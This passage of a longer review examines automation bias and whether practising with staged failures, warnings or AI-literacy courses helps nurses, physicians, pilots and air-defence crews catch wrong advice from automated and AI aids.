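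An early failure had a clearer effect on checking. Students who had experienced one looked at 97.4% of the information needed to verify later diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for those who hadn't, and the gap lasted for the whole two-hour session. Their trust slowly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. But a bad first experience can also do harm. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 study of imperfect aids, cites research in which people often underestimated how reliable such aids were, perhaps because they expected perfection and overreacted to errors. A nurse who has only seen the assistant succeed might follow its first wrong alert and then ignore later correct ones.

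#### Looking without seeing

The first Berlin experiment had more worrying results. It put 56 students into four groups of 14. One group always worked by hand, while the other three had aids that did progressively more, from diagnosing the fault to carrying out the whole repair once the student agreed. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

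Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading once the numbers stopped fitting the diagnosis, while those who missed it moved on at their usual pace. In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation straight after the decision and asked students what they had seen. Of the 11 students in this experiment who followed the wrong advice, six had skipped part of the check and five had completed it. Four of those five couldn't correctly report what they had looked at. Three said that a nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low.

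Fault-free practice may produce this. If every check confirms the diagnosis, the student learns the clicks but forgets the reason for them. If a hospital trained its nurses to open the record before accepting an alert, and then audited whether they opened it, it would count most of those 11 students as well trained.

The aids were still worth having. Students got nearly every diagnosis right when the advice was correct, compared with about 91% by hand. If all errors are equally harmful and people never improve after their first failure, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before students did better without it. Fault-free training can therefore still give good average results, but it leaves users unready for the aid's failures. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a wrong diagnosis does.

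#### When the assistant does more of the work

At the end of the first experiment, everyone went back to working by hand. The students whose aid had carried out the repairs were no better at stabilising the system than at the start, while those with the simpler aids had improved. All three groups had kept or improved their skill at diagnosis. Even a few hours with a working aid can keep people from building a skill, although the effect was small.

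Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, makes the more general claim that the more automation does, the more it helps when it is right and the more it hurts when it fails. In one of his examples, people controlled a simulated robotic arm. The guidance was correct for six trials, but on the seventh it used wrong coordinates that led the arm into a table. People whose autopilot followed the guidance did worse than those who only saw it as a line on the screen and steered for themselves. The Berlin results don't quite fit this claim. Between 36% and 50% of students followed the wrong diagnosis, depending on the aid, and the share was lowest with the aid that did the most. But with 14 students in a group, the samples are too small to refute Wickens's claim or give it much support.

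Wickens also describes an experiment in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that suggested ways to keep aircraft apart. The aid was perfectly reliable for several blocks, then recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought two aircraft into conflict. Half of the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes. They coped much better with this first failure, without additional failures in training, because the display let them see what was wrong with the advice.

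### Patriot crews in Iraq, 2003

Laboratory studies can't show what happens after years of work with real equipment. Accident investigations can, although they rarely isolate one cause.

Patriot is an American air defence system. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, its radar detects and identifies targets, a control station manages the launch, and people can override the automation. In semi-automatic mode the crew has to approve an engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, without casualties.

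Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports, quoting an Army briefing, that the officers who controlled Patriot batteries had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had "atrophied". Ballistic missiles leave little time for thought, so this training rewarded speed. The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado similarly found that crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and that their training had concentrated on generic threats, with too little on recognising false alarms.

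The Tornado's crew died after the Patriot system misclassified their aircraft as a missile flying at the battery. The Tornado also gave no response to the electronic signal used to identify aircraft. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. To save the Tornado, they would have had to doubt a symbol on their screen and look for evidence that it was wrong, while believing they were under attack. This is much harder than following a drill, and they had been drilled to do the opposite.

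After an "unacceptable" 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war had been attacks on friendly aircraft, the Army asked for a separate review of the human side, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory carried out. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* says the general who requested the review was worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". The team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

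John Hawley, the engineering psychologist who led the Army's effort, came to see the shootdowns as a complex mix of human and machine failures, as he explains in a 2017 paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank. He criticised training built on routine drills because a crew that only rehearses set procedures doesn't develop the judgement to supervise an automated system. In his view, giving such a system to a poorly trained crew makes it fully automatic in practice, regardless of the manual's rules on human control.

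The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, put more weight on the equipment. SpaceNews reported that the board thought Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. The board also blamed poor friend-or-foe identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board found the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

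These explanations are compatible. Better training might have led the crew to question the symbol, but they would still have had only one minute and no reliable second source to check it against.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both accidents began when a faulty sensor gave too high a reading for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Software called MCAS used that sensor to decide whether the nose was too high, so it repeatedly pushed the nose down. Wickens lists the crashes as a case of automation acting in ways its users don't expect because their understanding of it differs from how it works.

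The Lion Air pilots would have struggled to form a correct mental model because nobody had told them about MCAS. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals, and pilots who already flew the previous 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer-based course with no simulator session. Boeing reasoned that an unwanted MCAS movement would look like a runaway of the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. Pilots already knew that fault and had an established procedure for it, which required them to recognise the fault and switch off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser.

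Recognising it in the cockpit was much harder than this suggests, because the same bad sensor also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. After the second crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined how Boeing had tested its assumption about pilots. Boeing had moved the stabiliser while pilots flew a simulator, but had not reproduced the sensor failure. The pilots had in effect shown only that they could handle the fault without the other alarms.

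Indonesia's investigators listed the missing information about MCAS in manuals and training as a contributing factor in the Lion Air crash. They also listed the system's design, particularly its dependence on a single sensor, and mistakes in maintenance and in the crew's handling of the emergency. By the time of the second crash, Boeing had told airlines about the risk and pointed them to the runaway stabiliser procedure. The Ethiopian crew switched off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser enough by hand. Investigators disagreed about how much the crew's actions mattered, and American and French officials complained that Ethiopia's final report included too little about them.

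Before the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service, US regulators required new software that compares two sensors and can't keep pushing the nose down. They also required pilots to practise in a simulator. If the new software works, pilots should hardly ever need what they learned in the simulator.

The MCAS case shows that training on normal operation can leave pilots unaware that a system exists. MCAS did nothing that a pilot would notice in normal flight, so a course covering only what pilots would notice would omit it. This problem differs from complacency, because pilots can't be complacent about a system they have never heard of.

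### How much can these cases prove?

The 18% figure for Patriot reflects two shootdowns, which implies only about 11 engagements. Treated as a sample, 2 out of 11 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 52%. Engagements are also the wrong denominator for judging crews, because they leave out every friendly aircraft that a crew correctly let pass. Incident collections also leave out uneventful cases. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of NASA's aviation reporting system in which 77% of the incidents with suspected over-reliance involved a probable lapse of vigilance. Because the analysis covers only reported incidents, it doesn't measure how often pilots rely on automation without trouble.

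The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. If the aircraft had then been repaired properly, few people would have heard of that flight. To learn how much training matters, researchers would need to compare the training of crews who recovered with that of crews who didn't, across many failures. Accident reports don't provide that comparison.

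Blame can also shift over time. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, reports that the Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to the ship's navigation software. The Navy's review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators proficient with the older equipment. *Machine Failing* traces both this accident and the Patriot shootdowns to how the military buys and develops software.

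The user's experience can matter even when a system's design stays the same. The Berlin students all used the same software, and those who had seen it fail before did better. Some would still look to design rather than training. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on AI weapons, calls brittleness and opacity "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. That is mostly right about the equipment, since a Patriot crew couldn't have built itself a better way to identify aircraft.

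The systems in this section were mostly conventional automation, following rules that engineers had written. MCAS worked as its designers specified but went wrong because its input was wrong, so engineers could trace the failure afterwards and reproduce it for training. This is harder with an assistant based on machine learning. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that such a system, given a patient unlike those in its data, may not fail safely and can go on predicting a low risk of cancer with full confidence. The wrong advice in the AutoCAMS experiments is a fair model for this, because it also came without any sign of doubt. The assumption of five known kinds of error is less realistic, since a hospital may not know how many kinds of error its assistant makes, or whether the next software update will add another.

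A more recent friendly-fire incident, in Kuwait, may eventually add to the evidence on training. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* raises the possibility that a Kuwaiti Patriot battery was responsible, but anonymous officials quoted elsewhere blamed a fighter jet. The investigation was still under way, and the governments had not explained the cause. Until investigators establish what fired, nobody can say whether the operators' training played a part.

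## Does practising with failures prepare users for them?

The Berlin students who had already met one wrong diagnosis rarely followed the next. But they met it during the experiment, after their training was over, and nurses can't be left to learn this from failures on real patients. Failure practice moves the first failure into training, where nobody gets hurt. The experiments mostly show that this helps, but the benefit is narrower than one might expect.

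### Two missed alarms in ten

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 engineering students and later excluded one who hadn't followed the instructions. The students ran AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system, with an aid that raised an alarm when a component failed and offered a diagnosis with a list of steps, which the student then carried out. They also had two smaller tasks to keep them busy, recording a reading every minute and clicking on a symbol whenever it appeared.

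In a four-hour session, the students learned to find and manage faults by hand. Then, on another day, they practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid handled all ten faults correctly for half of the students, but gave the other half no alarm for two of the faults. To make sure that these students noticed the missed alarms, the experimenter had them write down every fault they found and, after each 20 minutes of practice, told them how they had done.

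A 100-minute test with 14 faults followed in the same session. The aid gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth. It handled the rest correctly.

| Students who made the error | Warned only | Warned, and practised with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
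| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

These percentages come from very few people: 8 of 10 students against 2 of 11 at the first missed alarm, and 2 of 9 against 2 of 11 at the second. The first difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percentage points.

The warning alone did little. Among students who had only been warned by an experimenter that the aid could fail, eight in ten still overlooked the first missed alarm later that day. A hospital that adds "the assistant can make mistakes" to its slides should not expect the sentence to help much.

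By the second missed alarm, the warned-only group had caught up. They had apparently learned about as much from one failure in the test as the other group had from two in training. So practice made a difference only at the first failure, but on a ward the first failure may harm a patient.

It isn't clear what the practice changed. In the two minutes before each fault, while the aid was silent, the practised students looked up about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the other group. They kept this up through the first nine faults. Yet the students who caught the first missed alarm hadn't been checking significantly more than those who overlooked it. Perhaps practice also gave students a better idea of what a fault without an alarm looks like.

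### Protection against one failure but not another

Practice with missed alarms had no visible effect on how students handled the wrong diagnosis. Of the 23 students, 17 followed it, in about equal proportions in both groups. With so few students, this result is still compatible with a real benefit of 30 percentage points. But there was no sign of a benefit in the students' checking either. Over the first nine faults, they opened on average 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, with no difference between the groups. Students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of these readings, while those who followed it had opened 49%.

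Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had already tried the reverse, in an experiment where, as Bahner and colleagues describe it, the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Students trained this way later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only received a warning. But when the aid gave no diagnosis, they checked for problems no more than the others did.

The students seem to have learned which function of the aid to doubt. Bahner and colleagues compare this with a distinction Meyer drew for simple warning systems, between acting when an alarm sounds and relaxing when it doesn't. A missed alarm is a reason not to relax, but it gives no reason to doubt the diagnosis once an alarm has sounded. Bahner and colleagues consider such specific trust desirable, because an aid with unreliable alarms may still give excellent diagnoses. It also means trainers can't count on one dramatic failure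 to make users careful in general. The separation may not hold for every system, however, since Muir and Moray had earlier found that distrust spreads from one function to another.

A course for the ward based on Tuesday's sepsis case would have patients deteriorate without an alert. The nurses might learn to check on patients who have no alerts, but still follow a mistaken on-screen suggestion to turn up the oxygen in bed 7 on Friday.

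In a later experiment, forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process plant with automatic fault repair. The automation always worked for one group, sometimes misdiagnosed faults for another, and sometimes missed faults for the third. A week later, everyone took a three-hour test that included both kinds of failure. Misdiagnoses led to many more errors than misses did, and people who had trained with misses were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. They may have come to believe that the automation sometimes misses a fault but is always right when it gives a diagnosis. If so, practising with only one kind of failure misled them about the other kind as well as leaving them unprepared for it.

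Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every automated function. For the ward assistant, that means at least missing alerts, false alerts and wrong suggestions, and also wrong orders if it can order blood tests itself. The experiments compared the aid's functions, so they don't show how finely a trainer has to divide the failures within each one. For example, they don't show whether a nurse who has practised with an out-of-date breathing rate would also notice that the assistant has mixed up two patients.

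### Variety and surprise

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies far more than most people who supervise automation. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested airline pilots on abnormal events, presented both as in their training and in unfamiliar ways. The pilots responded correctly and much alike when the events were presented as in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the events came unexpectedly. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail practises carrying out the response, but not noticing that something is wrong or working out what it is.

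In 2018, researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research institute, compared two ways of training pilots to handle failures. They put 20 airline pilots in a simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot flew 14 short runs in which an engine or the rudder failed. For ten pilots, the instructors announced every failure and repeated the same runs in blocks. For the other ten, they mixed the order of the runs and varied the wind, the timing and the side on which the failure occurred. At the start of each pair of runs, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong. After the first run, they learned what the fault was and how to respond to it.

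Both groups flew for about half an hour. In the test, the right engine slowly lost power and later the rudder lost most of its effect, a combination that neither group had practised. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway. Two of the other ten did, and four lost control. At low speed, strong thrust from the good engine could roll the aircraft further than the controls could correct. At the critical speed, the pilots with varied practice had that engine at 19% of full throttle on average, compared with 56% in the other group.

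The pilots also faced an unrelated surprise, a speed indicator that gradually drifted from the true speed, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how they handled it. Varied practice had prepared pilots for a new version of a problem they knew, but there was no sign that it helped them handle surprises in general. The Berlin students' learning was similarly specific. This is a reason for the ward to vary the causes within each kind of failure. For example, one missing alert could come from an out-of-date breathing rate, another from a loose sensor and a third from a patient mix-up.

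Pilots on the varied course took longer to identify the rudder failures during practice, because nobody had told them what to expect. An airline that judged the two courses by how smoothly practice went would have chosen the less effective one.

Ten pilots per group is a small sample, and the test came straight after the practice. The failures were also mechanical, and a pilot can feel an aircraft roll but gets no such signal from a wrong airport on a list. Varying the practice probably helps with AI assistants too, but the size of the benefit may differ.

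One proposal, based on similar reasoning, would have drivers of partly automated cars experience an icy road or a near-collision in a simulator, so that they learn when to trust the car's system and when to override it. But the Berlin results suggest that a driver who has practised taking over on ice may be no quicker to notice that the car has failed to detect a stopped lorry.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

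Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Yet Manzey also worked on the Berlin experiments, in which practising with failures cut the share of students who overlooked the first fault for which the system raised no alarm by about 60 percentage points. The review attributes such omission errors to automation bias, so the two findings seem to conflict.

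If "prevented" means eliminated, the Berlin results support the claim about training, since even the practised students overlooked some missed alarms and most of them followed the wrong diagnosis. If the claim is that training makes no difference, the results contradict it. The claim about instructions holds up better, because a warning left most students unprepared for the first missed alarm.

It is less certain that the Berlin results would apply at work. The participants were engineering students in their twenties, using one simulation in one laboratory, and they took the test straight after practising. A nurse might first encounter a missing alert eight months after her course. The later experiment with a one-week delay is only partly reassuring, because wrong diagnoses still caused many errors.

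Results also vary widely between similar experiments. Reichenbach and colleagues report that between 20% and 75% of participants in three earlier Berlin studies followed a wrong diagnosis. In their own experiment, 20.4% of the students meeting their first failure did so, compared with 74% of all students in the missed-alarm experiment. Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a practical test of diagnosing faults by hand, whereas Bahner and colleagues describe no such test. The aids and the timing also differed, so this comparison is weak evidence. Still, being able to do the job without the aid might protect people as much as practice with its failures does, so a hospital that can afford to train staff in only one of these should not assume that failure practice is the better choice.

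None of these experiments used a present-day AI assistant, though such systems can clearly mislead users too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience, but this doesn't show whether practising with failures reduces the harm. The AutoCAMS aid also had a short, fixed list of possible faults, so students could learn what each one looked like. With a language model that writes handover notes, a trainer could plant "chest clear on both sides" in the notes of a patient whose chest nobody has examined. Nurses might then learn to look for invented examinations and still miss an invented allergy.

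Experimenters could test this with working professionals. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study by Gillen in which 40 two-pilot crews flew demanding scenarios in a full flight simulator, some after brief training and some without it. Hospitals could run a similar study of nurses using an AI assistant, and retest some of the nurses months later. Until someone runs such a study, hospitals have a reasonable case for having nurses practise with failures, but little basis for assuming that the nurses will then catch most of the assistant's wrong suggestions.

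### Choosing and staging the failures

Failures that are hard to notice deserve more practice than their frequency suggests. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people monitor several automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. The participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and noticed fewer failures when their workload was high. The ward course should therefore include many cases in which the assistant fails to raise an alert, and nurses should practise with several patients at once.

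Wrong suggestions also need a large share of the practice, because Wickens and colleagues found that wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than losing the aid did. Practice with missed alarms gave the Berlin students no visible protection against wrong diagnoses, so a trainer can't save time by staging only missed alarms.

The table sketches a course for the ward nurse with 40 simulated patients. The numbers are a judgement, not a finding.

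| Patients | What the assistant does | What the nurse practises |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Is right, and looks right | Working at normal speed |
| 8 | Is right, but looks wrong at first | Checking before rejecting advice |
| 4 | Gives no alert for a patient who is deteriorating | Looking without a prompt |
| 4 | Raises a false alert and suggests treatment | Comparing the screen with the patient |
| 4 | Detects a real problem but suggests the wrong response | Choosing a response herself |

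Each of the twelve failures would have a different cause. The course takes three hours and 20 minutes, which covers 40 patients at five minutes each. With randomly chosen cases, it would take far more, about 2,300, to meet even five kinds of error by chance.

The experiments give little guidance on how many failures to stage. Two missed alarms among ten faults were enough to help the Berlin students on the same day, and a single wrong diagnosis at the start of a session was enough in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, but neither experiment compared different numbers of failures. Trainees who practise with several failures are less likely to mistake the details of a single case for the general lesson. A nurse who has practised only with an old breathing rate may learn to check only the age of breathing rates.

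Trainees should know that the assistant will sometimes fail during the course, but not when or how. Hiding the fact that failures are planned would gain little and might make trainees feel tricked. Announcing each failure would remove the need to notice it, which is what they most need to practise. The Delft method is a sensible compromise for someone new to a fault. The trainee first meets the fault unannounced, then gets an explanation, and then works through a second, different case.

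Feedback matters most when a trainee doesn't notice the failure, because she will otherwise count the case as one the assistant got right. That is why the students in the missed-alarm experiment had to write down every fault. Because their practice combined staged failures with feedback, the experiment can't show whether the failures would have helped without it.

An instructor also needs to find out whether the trainee took in what she checked. Reichenbach and colleagues stopped their simulation to ask students what they remembered. Of the 77 students who had caught the wrong diagnosis, only four couldn't recall everything they had checked, compared with four of the five who had checked everything and still followed the diagnosis. An instructor could likewise pause the simulation and ask the nurse what the breathing rate was and how old that reading was. If she opened the record but can't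 answer, she needs a different lesson from a nurse who never opened it.

### When failure practice teaches too much distrust

A course full of failures can teach nurses that the assistant is useless. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They say false alarms commonly cause it, often because whoever set the alarm's sensitivity did not consider how rare the real problem is. Slides from the National Academies likewise describe people who trust automation too little and ignore it or turn it off.

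A trainer can also overlook how rare failures are. Suppose half of all false alerts concern a patient who is sitting up and chatting, but only one in 20 real alerts does. If half of the alerts in training are false, then 250 false alerts and 25 real ones out of every 1,000 will concern a chatting patient. A nurse who assumes that alerts about chatting patients are false will be right 91% of the time during training.

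On the ward, only 5% of alerts are false. Out of 1,000 alerts, 25 false ones and about 48 real ones concern a chatting patient. If the nurse dismisses these alerts, as she learned to do in training, she will be wrong about two times in three, each time dismissing an alert for a patient who was deteriorating. The clue she learned is real, but training led her to overestimate how often an alert for a chatting patient is false on the ward.

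A little distrust can cancel the benefit of a lot of practice. Let *p* be the share of the assistant's advice that is wrong, *g* the increase in the share of wrong advice that nurses catch, and *d* the increase in the share of right advice that they reject. If both errors do equal harm, training helps only if

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *d*.

If 1% of the advice is wrong and practice raises the catch rate by 50 percentage points, the benefit disappears once *d* reaches about 0.5%, or one extra rejection for every 200 pieces of good advice. If following wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the limit rises to about one extra rejection in 20. The limit falls as the assistant becomes more accurate.

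The missed-alarm experiment can't show whether its practice had this drawback. Bahner and colleagues measured how much students checked, how often they overlooked faults, and whether they followed the wrong diagnosis. None of these measures would reveal whether students rejected correct diagnoses. The experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues is somewhat encouraging. In that setting, at least, students who had met an early failure checked more but took no significantly longer to decide whether to accept a diagnosis.

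The table includes eight patients for whom the assistant is right but looks wrong, to limit the distrust that practising with failures can cause. A nurse who rejects every odd-looking alert would fail those cases, and her instructor should discuss those mistakes as seriously as a missed sepsis. The instructor should also tell nurses that the assistant fails far more often in the course than on the ward, and give the real error rate if the hospital knows it. The course could end with a longer run of mostly correct cases, since such a run restored the Berlin students' trust without making them check less.

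The nurse should also learn to check again when she doubts the assistant's output, instead of rejecting it. If the woman in bed 7 is chatting, the nurse can move the probe to another finger and read the oxygen level again. In an emergency, the nurse may have to act before she can get a second reading. Whether she should treat the patient then depends on whether a needless treatment or a missed one would do more harm, and the hospital should decide that before it writes the training scenarios.

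## Does teaching people about AI protect them from its wrong advice?

Failure practice needs simulated patients, an instructor and several hours of each nurse's time. A general course on how AI systems work and how they tend to go wrong is cheaper, because one course can serve every department. Since February 2025, European law has also required organisations that use AI to attend to their staff's AI literacy. A general course might teach the ward nurse that an assistant can be wrong without showing any sign of doubt, and that its output depends on the quality of its data. Onboarding, by contrast, would teach her that this particular assistant takes breathing rates from the record, so its silence means little when the last entry is four hours old.

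The general course could plausibly help, because a nurse who doesn't know that a language model can invent a chest examination has no reason to check for one. But most of the Berlin students who had only heard a warning that their aid could fail still overlooked its first missed alarm. A long course might do more than a short warning, and there is now some evidence from physicians who took one.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

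*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate output critically. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o or ignore it and use ordinary medical references.

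The researchers randomly split the physicians into two groups. One group could see ChatGPT's six recommendations unaltered. For the other, the researchers had planted errors in three of them. Three physicians then marked the answers, without knowing which group each came from, on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones.

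The averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation because they include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, at about 28 points each. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors didn't affect the rest, those who consulted it lost about 40 points per case with flawed advice.

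The physicians also had over 12 minutes per case, which is generous. The trial's registration, reproduced on MedPath, lists time pressure and fatigue during long shifts among the factors that could worsen automation bias. Tired, rushed doctors might therefore have done worse than these participants.

### Two missing comparisons

Qazi's team concludes that wrong advice causes automation bias even in physicians with AI training. The trial does show that the course did not make physicians' accuracy independent of the advice. It can't show what the course achieved, because everyone had taken it. Suppose trained physicians lose *L*ₜ points when the advice contains errors, and untrained physicians lose *L*ᵤ. The protection from the course is then

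*L*ᵤ − *L*ₜ.

The trial estimated *L*ₜ at 14 points but had no untrained group from which to estimate *L*ᵤ. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points, the course halved the harm, and if they would have lost 14, it had no effect. They might even have lost less than 14, which would mean the course increased the harm, because teaching physicians to write prompts could also make them more willing to consult ChatGPT. Measuring the course's effect would require a larger trial as well as an untrained group, because the margin of error is about 6 points either way on the 14-point loss and would be about 8 on the difference between two such losses.

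The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so automation bias may not explain all of the 14 points. A physician who spotted a planted error and ignored the recommendation would not have been misled, but she would still have lacked the help that the other group received. That help can be substantial. Among the 58 AI-trained physicians who completed the same team's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%.

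The training might explain that large gain, since an American trial that did not require an AI course found almost none. That trial was *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives its median scores as 76% for physicians with a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A later simulation study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, mentions research suggesting that language models may help physicians more when combined with AI-literacy training.

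The two trials differed in much more than training. Without a language model, the American physicians scored about 30 points higher than the Pakistani ones, so they had less to gain. Even allowing for this, the trained physicians in Pakistan got more out of the model. They closed about 70% of the gap between unaided physicians and the model alone, while the Americans closed about an eighth of theirs.

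But that doesn't mean the trained physicians were better at judging advice. When a model is usually right, a physician who copies all its answers will score as well as the model. The large gain in the earlier trial and the loss in the later one could both have come from physicians' willingness to follow ChatGPT. A course that increased this willingness would look excellent in a trial without planted errors.

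Medical experience may protect people more than knowledge of AI does, since a physician who knows the right answer can recognise a wrong one. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports figures from the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists first saw ten correct AI suggestions, then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with bad suggestions.

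### A warning beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) put a warning next to the recommendation instead of relying on physicians to remember a course. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training each worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. For every physician, three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of its accuracy on the current case, shown as a number and a red, amber or green light. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

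Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so AI training had left room for improvement. The trial can't show which cues helped, because the same physicians saw all of them. A course could teach the general accuracy figure, but the rating of each case is a second opinion from three other systems, so its effect shouldn't count as evidence for training.

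The light is also an automated aid that can fail. Suppose each of the three models approves 20% of wrong recommendations. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve the same wrong recommendation less than 1% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, all three could approve up to 20% of wrong recommendations, and the physician would see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis. Other models may spot errors that researchers plant in ChatGPT's output more easily than errors ChatGPT makes itself, because they might make those errors too. The trial supports the cues only for planted errors, so a hospital would still have to test them on real ones.

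### A lecture for students, and a law course for nurses

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then a diagnostic case to work on with a chatbot. The students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using the chatbot. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 became less accurate, and the rest stayed the same. Students who started out weakest gained the most, though they had the most room to improve and might have done somewhat better on any second attempt.

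The lecture didn't stop those 26 students from changing a better answer to a worse one. The study had no group that skipped the lecture, so we can't tell whether it raised or lowered that number. Hayden and colleagues also report that both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, and they suggest that students couldn't reliably tell helpful from harmful influence. This is weak evidence, because the students rated how much the AI had influenced them, and a student it had misled would be right to say that it had influenced her a lot.

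A Romanian study comes closer to the invented ward. Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*, studied 87 nurses whose hospital used an AI system to monitor patients and send alerts to the nursing station. Auditors looked at ten of each nurse's responses to alerts. To pass, a nurse had to meet five requirements throughout:

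- record that she had verified the output before acting on it
- record the name and version of the system
- note that she had told the patient about the AI's role, where the hospital required this
- report any implausible output
- keep patient data out of unapproved AI tools

Forty-four nurses passed. Of those who had attended a course of at least four hours on AI law, data protection and hospital policy, 70.3% passed, compared with 36.0% of the others. But the hospital had not assigned nurses to the course at random, and 86% of attendees had a bachelor's or master's degree, compared with half of the rest. When the researchers weighted the groups to make them more alike, the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

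Scores on a 24-question test had a much stronger link with passing the audit. Each extra ten points was associated with about five times the odds of passing, after adjustment for training, qualifications and other differences. Tănase and colleagues warn that the test and the audit drew on the same rules, so the test partly measured whether nurses knew what the auditors would look for. The nurses also took the test after the period the auditors examined, so it isn't clear whether the knowledge or the good habits came first.

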